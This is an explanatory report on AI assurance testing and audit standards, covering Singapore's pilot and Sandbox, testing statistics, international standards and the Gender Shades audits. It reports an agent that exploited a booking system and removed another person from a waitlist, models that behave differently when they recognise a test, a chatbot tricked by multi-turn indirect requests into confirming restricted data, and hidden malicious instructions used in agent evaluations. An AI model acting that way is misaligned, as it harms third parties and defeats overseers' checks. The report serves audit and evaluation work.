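In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of Guardrails AI, underestimates how many prompts testers need to find rare failures. He writes that for 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, testers need about 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That many prompts would produce one failure on average, but the chance of producing at least one is only about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). For 99.99% confidence, a tester needs about 92,100 prompts, because ln(0.0001)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 92,100.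 The correct figure strengthens his argument that testers cannot find rare failures by brute force.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and rephrases each one ten times, the 300 results may carry little more information than 30, and the upper bound could be closer to 9.5% than 1%. The cases must also resemble real use. Hostile prompts show how often a particular set of attacks works, not how often ordinary users will see a failure. The evaluator also has to notice the failures. If it catches only 90% of them, 300 apparent passes put the upper bound at 1.1%.

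### Results that stayed private

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA did not ask to see the test results. The pilot therefore provides evidence about how firms test applications, but not about whether the 17 applications were safe or accurate, or how many of them changed as a result. New York's law, by contrast, led to published ratios with little explanation of the data and decisions behind them.

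The participants' accounts also call for some caution, because the participants volunteered and the testing firms had a commercial interest in demonstrating their services. Some testers were reluctant to reveal much about their methods, particularly for hostile testing. Their reports of difficulties are still fairly credible, because a firm gains little by admitting that it lacked data or could not reproduce a result.

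The Global AI Assurance Sandbox kept the pilot's approach. It replaced the pilot on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) tells participants to publish their methods, difficulties and effort but lets them keep their results confidential. Regulators may observe, but participants can decline to involve them, and the organisers did not expect regulators to certify anything.

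By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total may include the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group contained 13. An accreditation programme for testers was announced at the same event.

### Testing agents in the Sandbox

An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out steps, often with other tools. Only three of the pilot's applications used language models to run agents, and the Sandbox's organisers listed agents among the areas they wanted to add.

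One of the new case studies, *CityInsights*, includes some results. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property group, has a chatbot that lets managers ask about the company's property, finance and hospitality data. One agent checks each manager's permissions and passes the question to another agent that handles the relevant kind of data. Knovel Engineering tested seven accounts against four areas of data.

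The chatbot generally refused when a manager directly requested data they were not allowed to see. But it sometimes confirmed or corrected restricted information when the request was indirect and followed several turns of legitimate conversation. Both conditions were necessary, so a tester who asked each of the same questions in a new session would have concluded that the access limits worked.

Knovel also reported that rewording a question could change a figure. Its published example, a lease measure of 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 in another, could be due to rounding. More seriously, the chatbot sometimes answered "unknown" when the data contained a value.

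The company fixed the access problem and the inconsistent figures, and Knovel tested the chatbot again. The fixes worked, but they made the chatbot refuse to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had done so properly before. The company might not have noticed this if Knovel had not repeated the earlier tests. The work covered about 1,000 interactions and took about 290 hours, of which Knovel contributed 240.

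*SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes a test of recruitment software from impress.ai. The software has a feature that interviews candidates by chat and chooses follow-up questions without human involvement. Because each reply depends on the conversation so far, the testing firm, Asenion, had difficulty restarting interviews from the same point. The feature also had no testing interface, so the two companies had to write special software to reach it.

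Asenion stopped testing a category of risk as soon as one attack succeeded, and rated that risk high. This rule came from IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines that drew on the pilot. If no attack succeeded, Asenion kept testing until it was 95% confident that the failure rate was no more than 1%. By the formula above, that takes 299 independent tests without a failure. A language model graded the replies, and human reviewers could overrule it.

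Asenion calculated the impact ratios set out in New York's Local Law 144 for the features that score candidates. It used invented CVs because it had little historical data, and created another set of CVs to match Singapore's population. The project took about 220 hours over four months. According to impress.ai, its product plans now describe the risks of new features and how to reduce them.

Applications that reuse earlier decisions are also harder to test. *Agents for Financial Accounting and Reporting* covers software from Earlybird that reads invoices, classifies payments and matches them with bank records. When it recognises a pattern, it reuses its earlier decision to save time. If it misclassified a supplier's January invoice and stored the result, it could repeat the error every month until December. A tester who followed that supplier's invoices for the whole year would then see 12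 errors, while one who fed in 12 unrelated invoices would see only one. It would be wrong to count the 12 errors as independent tests, because they would have a single cause.

Knovel therefore tested both single documents and sequences in which earlier transactions could influence later ones. It used about 100 documents, some of which it had blurred, rotated or compressed to imitate poor scans. When Knovel tried isolated documents designed to mislead the software, the effects did not spread to later work. For the sequences, the case study reports only that the tests highlighted the need for several layers of checks and human oversight. Earlybird spent three days on the project and Knovel spent 25.

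### One model, three sets of scores

The pilot and Sandbox rarely had two firms run the same test on the same application, so they cannot show whether different testers would get the same result. Government AI safety institutes investigated this in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested one model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. These included GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer.

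| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three teams gave the model eight worked examples before each mathematics problem, and the US and Singapore teams used the same eight. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the US score. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the differences to the limit on how much the model could write while reasoning and to how the software picked out the final answer. A limit that is too low can cut the model off before it answers, and a program that checks for "12" may reject "12 apples".

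Such details could change the result of an audit. With a pass mark of 90% correct, the model would have failed Singapore's first test and passed the other two. The UK and US teams gave margins of error of about half a percentage point, but these reflect only chance, not mistakes or differences in method.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 came instead from differences in the instructions given to the model, not from an error. The US team told the model to reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. The F1 score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The US score was more than nine points above the British one. The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with careful preparation, but an auditor of a live application would normally want to test the instructions the application uses.

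Under the network's 2026 guidance, testers should record each change to a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves tests of agents largely to other publications.

The institutes had already tested agents together in July 2025, in the network's third joint exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later one published by the network. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, using simulated tools, and two other models judged them. The tasks tested whether the agents would assist fraud or leak sensitive information.

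The institutes had to decide what counted as safe behaviour. If an agent found a malicious instruction hidden in a file while doing an ordinary task, it passed by ignoring the instruction and failed by refusing the whole task. On ambiguous tasks, an agent could also fail because it could not use its tools. The pass rate therefore mixed safety with competence. For example, an agent that leaks data in 10 of 100 tasks and cannot complete another 20 has a pass rate of 70%. One that leaks data in 25 tasks but completes the rest scores 75% and looks safer.

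The exercise also suggested that agents could mishandle sensitive data when nobody was attacking them. The Singapore and Korean institutes tested this further in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), using 12 routine tasks such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They checked whether an agent recognised that information such as a password was sensitive, and whether it considered who would receive it.

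## Which frameworks and pilots have shaped today's assurance standards?

After Singapore's 2025 pilot, some testing firms asked for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would get the same result. They also wanted a scheme to accredit testers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. Singapore has since published a testing guide, proposed an international standard and accredited five firms. Other bodies have written standards that closely resemble earlier audit procedures, but the resemblance doesn't prove that they drew on those procedures.

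Three kinds of evidence can show that a framework or pilot influenced a standard. A citation is the weakest, because a committee can cite a paper without using it. A specific step, figure or example repeated from the earlier work is better evidence. The link is strongest if the same people or organisation produced both, although they may have changed their minds in between. Without any of these, the two groups may have had the same idea independently or taken it from an older source.

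### From the pilot to the Starter Kit

The pilot's organisers wanted it to inform future standards and lay the groundwork for accreditation, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. IMDA ran the pilot with the foundation, and in January 2026 it published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on large language models before release.

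This link meets every criterion. The same agency was responsible for both projects. It calls the pilot a rich source of insights, cites the main report, and uses the test of Changi Airport's chatbot as an example of automated red teaming.

IMDA also repeats Safeer Mohiuddin's mistaken figure of roughly 10,000 prompts for catching very rare failures and refers readers to the pilot's report. The correct number is about nine times as large.

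The consultation draft covered four risks: invented or inaccurate answers, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and hostile prompts. Version 1.0 added bias in decisions. A company first chooses the risks that matter for its application and sets a pass mark for each. It then tests the finished application, and separately tests components such as document search to locate faults.

IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because a medical chatbot needs to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries. Each organisation should choose its own pass mark before testing, so that it cannot change it later to suit the results. For content that is illegal or could cause severe harm, IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. For other risks, an organisation can compare its application with an earlier version, the underlying model, a rival product or people doing the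 same job.

Comparing an application with a company's staff is demanding because the company must measure how often the staff make mistakes, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers. Other comparisons may be too easy to pass. For a new kind of application, IMDA lets a company base its pass mark on a quick sample test, so the company could choose a mark the application has already met. A company may also lower the mark after testing if it can justify the change, for example because another safeguard will catch errors. Readers therefore learn little from a passing result unless they also know what the pass mark was and when the company set it.

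IMDA also recommends small samples, with a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an application passes all of 50 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%, and after 200 passes it could be 1.5%. Even the rule of no failures therefore gives less protection than it seems to, unless a company tests far more than the minimum.

In October 2026 IMDA released a second kit, for testing AI agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, describes it as an extension of the January guidelines. It also draws on the Sandbox that replaced the pilot, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). At the launch, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent that, when asked to book a gym class in Australia, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person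 from the waitlist. A tester who read only the agent's last message might have seen a successful booking. The kit has testers check which tools and data an agent used and whether it stayed within its permissions.

### The draft international standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are jointly developing ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers the testing of generative AI, including benchmarking and red teaming. Singapore proposed it, and IMDA and EnterpriseSG's press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (20 April 2026) describes it as building on the Starter Kit and the Sandbox.

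The dates make this claim harder to accept as it stands. *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), shows that voting on whether to start the project had closed (stage 10.60) by 10 June 2025. The Sandbox did not open until July, and version 1.0 of the Starter Kit was seven months away. These votes usually take two or three months, so Singapore probably wrote the proposal before the pilot had reported its findings.

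The proposal text in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* mentions Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's testing software. It also cites the joint exercises run by government AI safety institutes, including the 2024 exercise that produced three different sets of scores for one model. It does not mention the pilot or the Starter Kit.

Singapore may have added lessons from the pilot later. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the start of the project to 12 September 2025, and ISO reports that a working group has since prepared a draft. Singapore clearly took part in both efforts, but an international group takes over a proposal once ISO accepts it. The press release is so far the only evidence that the draft uses the Starter Kit's content.

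ISO's listing from mid-2026 shows an early-stage project for a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses for subjects that are still developing or not ready for a full international standard. The project covers only generative AI systems that take text prompts and produce text. The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts, so an auditor would need another method to check whether someone had tampered with a model's training data.

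The proposal deliberately leaves out figures such as a minimum number of prompts, which keeps the Starter Kit's mistaken figure of 10,000 out of an international standard. But one tester could use 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both might comply. BSI's page lists comparable results as one reason for the project, and whether results are comparable will depend on how fully testers must describe what they did.

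### Singapore's accredited testers

In May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. Businesses that want outside testing struggle to find it because nobody has clearly defined what makes an AI testing firm qualified, the foundation said, according to Singapore's Economic Development Board. The foundation launched the programme on 14 October, and Chee reported that five firms qualified in the first round: PwC Singapore, Resaro, Vulcan, Knovel Engineering and AIDX Tech.

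The AI Verify Foundation checks each firm's testing services against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, which wrote the Starter Kit.

All five firms are also on the AI Verify Foundation's list of testers in the pilot. IMDA thanks AIDX, Resaro and Vulcan for supporting the Starter Kit, so these firms helped with the guidelines that the foundation uses to judge them. This overlap is hard to avoid when there are few specialists, and it makes sense to accredit firms with experience of real applications first. But a newcomer with a different method, even a better one, may find it harder to qualify.

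The criteria published before the launch included nothing about independence from clients. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said in May that accreditation would let firms prove their independence as well as their competence, according to the AI Verify Foundation. But a competent tester may still depend on a client for future work, and an assessment against the published criteria would not reveal that.

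Accreditation covers specific kinds of testing, and Ng stressed that it does not qualify a firm to test every AI system. The AI Verify Foundation also warns buyers that it does not guarantee the safety of the systems that accredited firms test. An assessment addresses an agreed list of risks at one point in time, so it does not cover later updates.

Buyers may soon have to compare several such badges. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reported in August that CREST, a membership body for cybersecurity companies, had launched a standard and accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI. A firm that is good at testing a chatbot's security is not necessarily good at checking its medical summaries.

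### Did SMACTR influence NIST?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An online Playbook suggests actions for each. NIST had asked for public comments in 2021, and the submissions include *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the paper that introduced SMACTR, but this doesn't show that NIST used the paper.

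Some of the Playbook's advice is very similar to SMACTR's. In *Measure*, NIST recommends regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. It also recommends model cards and datasheets, which SMACTR auditors collect. In *Govern*, NIST describes a typical risk score as impact multiplied by likelihood, much like the scoring in failure modes and effects analysis.

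Alongside its advice on separate assessors, NIST cites the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing financial models and an engineering standard's definition of independent verification. Both are older than SMACTR, which NIST does not cite there. Alongside its advice on documentation, it cites the original paper on model cards. Five of that paper's nine authors also helped write SMACTR, so some of the same researchers influenced the Playbook, but through a different paper.

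NIST's framework seems to resemble SMACTR's audit procedure without being derived from it. SMACTR's stages take one product from a first review to a report, while NIST describes how an organisation should manage risk continuously. Both include a step called mapping, but SMACTR auditors use it largely to find out who built what, and NIST uses it to identify the setting and the risks.

NIST also recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems, which AstraZeneca and the Dutch government both lacked. This advice may come from banking rather than from their audits. NIST's references for it include a US banking regulator's handbook, and banks had already kept inventories of their models for years.

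The AI Verify Foundation reports that Singapore and NIST have published crosswalks between their frameworks. A crosswalk matches the requirements in one document with those in another, so that a company can reuse work it did for one to meet the other. The crosswalks show that the frameworks are compatible, not that either copied the other. NIST is now revising its framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

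### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard published in December 2023, requires organisations that follow it to set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct the problems they find. It shares its structure with ISO's standards for quality and information security. The internal audit requirement comes from that structure, so it is not evidence of SMACTR's influence either.

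Suppose the vendor of the ranking tool applies for a certificate. The certification body checks whether the vendor has a process for assessing risks, follows it and acts on the results. It may look at the ranking tool as an example. But the standard contains no minimum impact ratio, so in principle the vendor could measure a ratio of 0.43, record it, accept the risk under its own policy and still be certified. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so an employer should check that it covers the product it wants to buy.

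The certificate is still useful. An organisation that keeps good records and has someone in charge of bias will probably find faults sooner, and an auditor will have more to examine. Several of the algorithms that failed the Dutch audit had problems that a management system should catch, such as poor control over who could change the software.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. That standard bars a certification body from advising a client on how to set up the management system it will later certify. Some of New York's bias auditors did not keep these two roles separate. The client still chooses and pays the certification body.

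National accreditation bodies then check the certification bodies. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) ran a pilot before accrediting any certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, said the pilot had laid the foundations for a consistent approach. The pilot clearly shaped how UKAS judges certification bodies, but it did not change what ISO/IEC 42001 requires of companies.

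UKAS gave its first such accreditation to BSI, which also held one from the Dutch accreditation body, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS* (2025). As Britain's national standards body, BSI also helps write international standards, and it earns money by certifying companies against them.

A buyer is relying on UKAS's check of BSI, BSI's check of the vendor's management, and the vendor's check of its own tool. Only the vendor's check necessarily involves measuring how the tool treats applicants.

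### capAI and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before they put it on the market. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the company that provides the system does this assessment itself, without an outside auditor. The company checks that its quality management complies with the Act, compares the system's technical documents with the requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match those documents.

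Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those products, which often involves a notified body too.

In March 2022, a team led from the University of Oxford published capAI, a procedure for these assessments. The team included Luciano Floridi and Jakob Mökander, who had studied AstraZeneca's audit. A company using capAI completes an internal review that covers the system's design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. It also prepares a summary for the EU's public database and can publish a scorecard for customers and other outsiders.

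capAI and the final Act have a lot in common, but capAI did not supply the Act's procedure. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 already let most companies assess themselves, and the Oxford team wrote capAI to fit that draft. The Act does not cite capAI. Lawmakers also added duties after the draft, including an assessment of effects on fundamental rights by some organisations that use high-risk systems, so a company following the 2022 version unchanged would miss some of them.

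Companies can make their assessments easier by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to meet the Act's requirements, and the European bodies have drafted a separate standard for quality management, prEN 18286. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore still has to carry out the conformity assessment.

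The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the harmonised standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to approve the change.

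### The UK's roadmap

In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for building a market in third-party AI assurance. To raise quality, the government considered certifying professionals, certifying the process an auditor uses, and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with the professionals. It also planned an expert group to develop a code of ethics and a list of skills, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

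ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, explains why the government hesitated over the other two options, certifying processes and accrediting firms. A certified process could prove too static while AI is changing quickly. Accreditation would confirm that a firm was competent, impartial and consistent, but its main drawback is that it needs technical standards to judge firms against.

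Accreditation has nevertheless moved ahead for management systems, which already had a standard. UKAS described its ISO/IEC 42001 project as aligned with the government's strategy. BSI's accreditation came less than three months after the roadmap, too soon for the roadmap to have caused it, since UKAS was already working on the project.

CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) describes a testing framework for government departments, with 11 principles and a set of tests that teams can combine according to the type of system and the risk. Officials published a trial version in June 2025, before the roadmap, and developed it through a workshop and comments from departments. The guidance is for teams testing their own systems, so it doesn't help buyers judge which outside auditor to trust.

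Australia moved more directly from pilot to guidance. Late in 2024, twenty-one government agencies tried out a draft tool for assessing the effects of AI projects. The government's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) published the findings a year later to guide changes to the tool. As in Singapore, the same body ran the pilot and controlled the document that the pilot was meant to improve.

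### The argument over standardising early

Supporters of early standards want comparable results. After the pilot, Yifan Jia of AIDX asked for standards that would let people compare results from different tools and vendors, the AI Verify Foundation reported. Testers can score the same model differently, as the government institutes did, and a buyer comparing results from two commercial testers could easily mistake such a gap for a difference between two products.

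Early standards could also help good auditors compete. Buyers have little reason to pay more for careful testing if they cannot tell it from careless testing. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro told the pilot's organisers that accrediting testers and their methods could help make assessments consistent. His firm now benefits from accreditation, but the argument does not depend on that.

Critics worry that standards will preserve weak methods. The mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts went from a guest article to a government guide in about eight months, despite a public consultation with more than 60 companies. If accredited firms now test against that guide, the error could spread to their work. AI is also changing faster than these documents. IMDA needed a separate kit for agents nine months after the first one, while the ISO project on text systems was still at an early stage.

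A weak method does more harm when it is harder to correct. IMDA plans to revise the Starter Kit in stages and can fix a figure in the next version. ISO normally reviews a technical specification within three years of publication. Laws can take even longer to change. New York's rules still require the median method for tools that only give scores, although researchers showed its weakness in 2023.

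The case for acting early is therefore strongest for rules about reporting. A standard could require testers to state how many independent prompts they used, which version of the system they tested, how they graded the answers, how often the grader was wrong, and who chose the pass mark and when. These facts would remain useful if methods improved, and they would help a reader spot a test that was too small or see why two results differed.

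Setting pass marks and minimum sample sizes now is riskier, because few testers have published the results needed to choose them well. Singapore's pilot and Sandbox could have supplied some of that evidence, but they let participants keep their results private. A committee can therefore learn from the case studies which tests were practical, but not which ones best predicted failures in real use.

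## What makes an audit lead to change?

Standards and accreditation can make audits more reliable, but an organisation can still ignore a reliable report. Learning whether an audit changed a system requires testing the system again, which researchers have seldom done. The clearest case is Gender Shades, an audit of commercial face-analysis software.

### Gender Shades and the retest

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini worked on an art installation that followed people's head movements. Its commercial face-tracking software did not work reliably for people with darker skin. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that she then submitted photos of her own face to several programs. Some did not detect a face, and those that did got her sex wrong.

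*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese product, that label faces male or female. In two existing sets of test photos, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well while doing badly on everyone else. The researchers assembled more than 1,200 photos of members of parliament, with a better balance of sexes and skin colours, and ran them through the programs in May 2017.

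The three programs were wrong at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men, but 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin, two of the programs were wrong about 47% of the time, only slightly better than random guessing.

The researchers had the same access to the programs as any software developer. In December 2017 they sent each company the paper with the companies' names removed, and in February 2018 they published the names. Security researchers who find a software flaw follow a similar procedure, giving the company a limited time to respond before they tell the public. Naming three competitors together also gave each a reason not to be the last to improve.

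*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 on the three companies named in the original study, all of which had released new versions of their systems by then. It also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error, darker-skinned women: 2017 | 2018 | Error, all faces: 2017 | 2018 |
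|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

The results show that companies could greatly reduce the errors within months. They are weaker evidence that public naming was the reason, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon would have improved by almost 19 percentage points, slightly more than IBM, if its error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% that year, but not at all if the rate had been 31%. The researchers also did not pick the two companies at random. They chose Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to Gender Shades.

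The companies' own accounts give limited evidence of whether the audit caused their improvements. Ruchir Puri of IBM told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it wasn't "specifically a response" to Buolamwini's paper. IBM must therefore have started months before it received the results, although Puri also said the company had tried to address her questions directly. Microsoft's improvement is easier to connect to the audit. Its announcement mentioned Gender Shades, and VentureBeat reported that the company had expanded its training photos to cover both sexes and more skin tones and ages. Face++ cut its error rates by more percentage points than Microsoft did but said little in English about why.

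The measured size of an improvement depends on which answers the tester counts. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that the researchers measured. IBM counted only the answers in which its program was more than 99% confident, while the researchers counted every answer. A customer who needed an answer for every face would have seen an error rate closer to 17%.

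The audit also covered only one task. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms for face recognition, which compares photos to check whether they show the same person. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A company could fix the fault that Gender Shades measured and still sell police a face recognition program that mistook one Black woman for another.

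*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (Buolamwini, 2019) used the audit's findings to ask the US Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until proper rules existed. San Francisco had just banned the technology, but Congress did not pass a moratorium. In June 2020, IBM left the market, Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. These decisions followed nationwide protests over racism and policing, so the audit was probably only one of several causes.

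IBM's response, a dataset meant to make face analysis work for more people, caused a new problem because it used photos from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to such use.

These figures describe software from 2017 and 2018. Amazon told VentureBeat that it had made a significant update in November 2018, three months after the retest.

### Which audits had consequences

In *AI auditing*, Abeba Birhane, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues looked for the consequences of audits across the whole field. They collected 341 academic papers published from 2018 to 2022. Some examined a product, model or algorithm, and others a dataset. A third group, which they call ecosystem audits, studied the people and institutions around a system, for example by holding workshops with families affected by a child-welfare algorithm. The rest were about auditing itself.

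Most of the papers that examined products stopped at diagnosing a fault. Only 14% of their abstracts contained the word "accountability", compared with 33% for ecosystem audits. The team also reviewed work by six kinds of auditor outside universities and recorded what had happened afterwards:

| Auditors | Examples of consequences |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A US settlement stopped Facebook using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements |
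| Civil society groups | A court stopped an algorithm from cutting support for disabled people in Idaho |
| Law firms | After legal challenges by the non-profit Foxglove, the UK dropped algorithms for grading exams and sorting visa applications |
| Government bodies | The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million over children's data |
| Corporate audit reports | Companies changed some practices or promised to |
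| Consultancies | Mostly unclear |
| Academics | Often unclear, with exceptions such as Gender Shades |

Birhane and colleagues concluded that journalists' audits had the greatest impact. They found that effective auditors tended to name a specific target and say what they wanted it to do. These auditors also worked with the people the system had harmed, and put effort into finding harms and publicising results as well as measuring error rates. It mattered less whether an audit came before or after launch, or whether the auditor had a contract with the company.

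The list is plausible, but it comes from the researchers' reading of cases, not a statistical comparison. They picked prominent organisations, such as ProPublica and The Markup, whose successes are well known. Journalists may also choose systems that already look scandalous, which would make change more likely whatever method they used. Academic audits often take years to have an effect, so a review may miss it. The evidence that specific audits work better relies partly on Gender Shades, and Raji helped write both the review and the 2019 retest.

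In several cases in the table, change also required someone with power over the auditee. In Idaho a judge could order the state to stop, and in the Facebook settlement the US Justice Department could take the company to court. An audit gave them evidence that the agency or company could not simply ignore.

### What an auditor can learn from outputs

An auditor who wants to force a change needs evidence that the auditee cannot easily dismiss. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argue that to gather such evidence, every auditor should at least be able to query the finished system. Two models trained on the same data can treat people differently because of other choices in training, so an auditor who sees only the data cannot tell how fair either model is.

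An auditor can test some claims using only a system's outputs. If a vendor says that its ranking tool selects women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, the auditor can submit a set of applications and compare the selection rates, without seeing the code or knowing why the tool ranks one applicant above another. The applications must resemble those the employer receives, so the auditor may need some of the employer's records to choose them.

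Other claims concern what the developer did or intended. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. An outsider could have noticed many angry posts in the feed, but if Facebook had claimed that it checked the formula for such effects before using it, testing that claim would have required the formula, internal documents and probably interviews. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of these design choices might have led the company to justify or abandon them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists inconsistent documentation among the main obstacles to auditing, so even an auditor with full access may find no record of the developer's reasons.

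The starting assumption of an audit also affects how much an auditee will share. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of one of two presumptions. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, the system passes unless the data convincingly show otherwise. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the auditee has to supply convincing data that it does.

Suppose an employer hands over records for 20 men and 20 women, and ten of the men and six of the women advanced. The impact ratio is 0.6, but with so few people the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.27 to 1.33. An auditor who presumes compliance cannot rule out a ratio of 0.8, so the tool passes. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women and the same selection rates, the range narrows to about 0.55 to 0.65 and the tool fails. This employer is therefore better off withholding records. If the auditor instead presumed noncompliance,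 the tool would not pass on the small sample, and an employer with a fair tool would want to provide more records.

New York's Local Law 144 calls for enough data to be "statistically significant" but does not specify which presumption auditors should start from. As Cen and Alur point out, a significant result can only reject that presumption. If auditors presume that a tool complies, and it does, no amount of data will give them a significant result.

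### When a system behaves differently under test

The results an auditor gets by querying a system may not match how it behaves in practice. A company could give auditors a different version from the one its customers use, and even an honest company may run software that treats testers differently. A social media platform, for instance, may detect an auditor's automated accounts and show them something that real users never see. Cen and Alur write that query results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, but later in the same paper they list ensuring this as a problem for future research, which is the safer position.

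Language models have made this problem harder. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers found that some advanced models could often tell a test from ordinary use and could behave differently as a result, even if the developer hadn't intended it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary cases, and an auditor runs 300 independent tests. If the model behaves normally throughout, the chance that the auditor sees no failures is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. But if it recognises 270 of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 30 can reveal a failure, and the chance of seeing none rises to 0.98^30, or about 55%.

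Running more tests of the same kind would help only slowly. An auditor would do better to make the tests resemble ordinary use, or to compare the results with records of what the system did for real users. That comparison requires logs that only the auditee has, so an auditor may need more than access to outputs even to support a claim about how the system behaves.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

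Better access does not help an auditor who is afraid to use it. An auditee can influence an audit by choosing a lenient auditor, setting the fee and scope, or hiring someone else the next year. The platform X, for example, changed auditors after a critical report under the EU's Digital Services Act. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that as audits become part of law and corporate policy, the industry needs shared expectations of their goals and procedures. Without these, a company can use a weak audit to look accountable.

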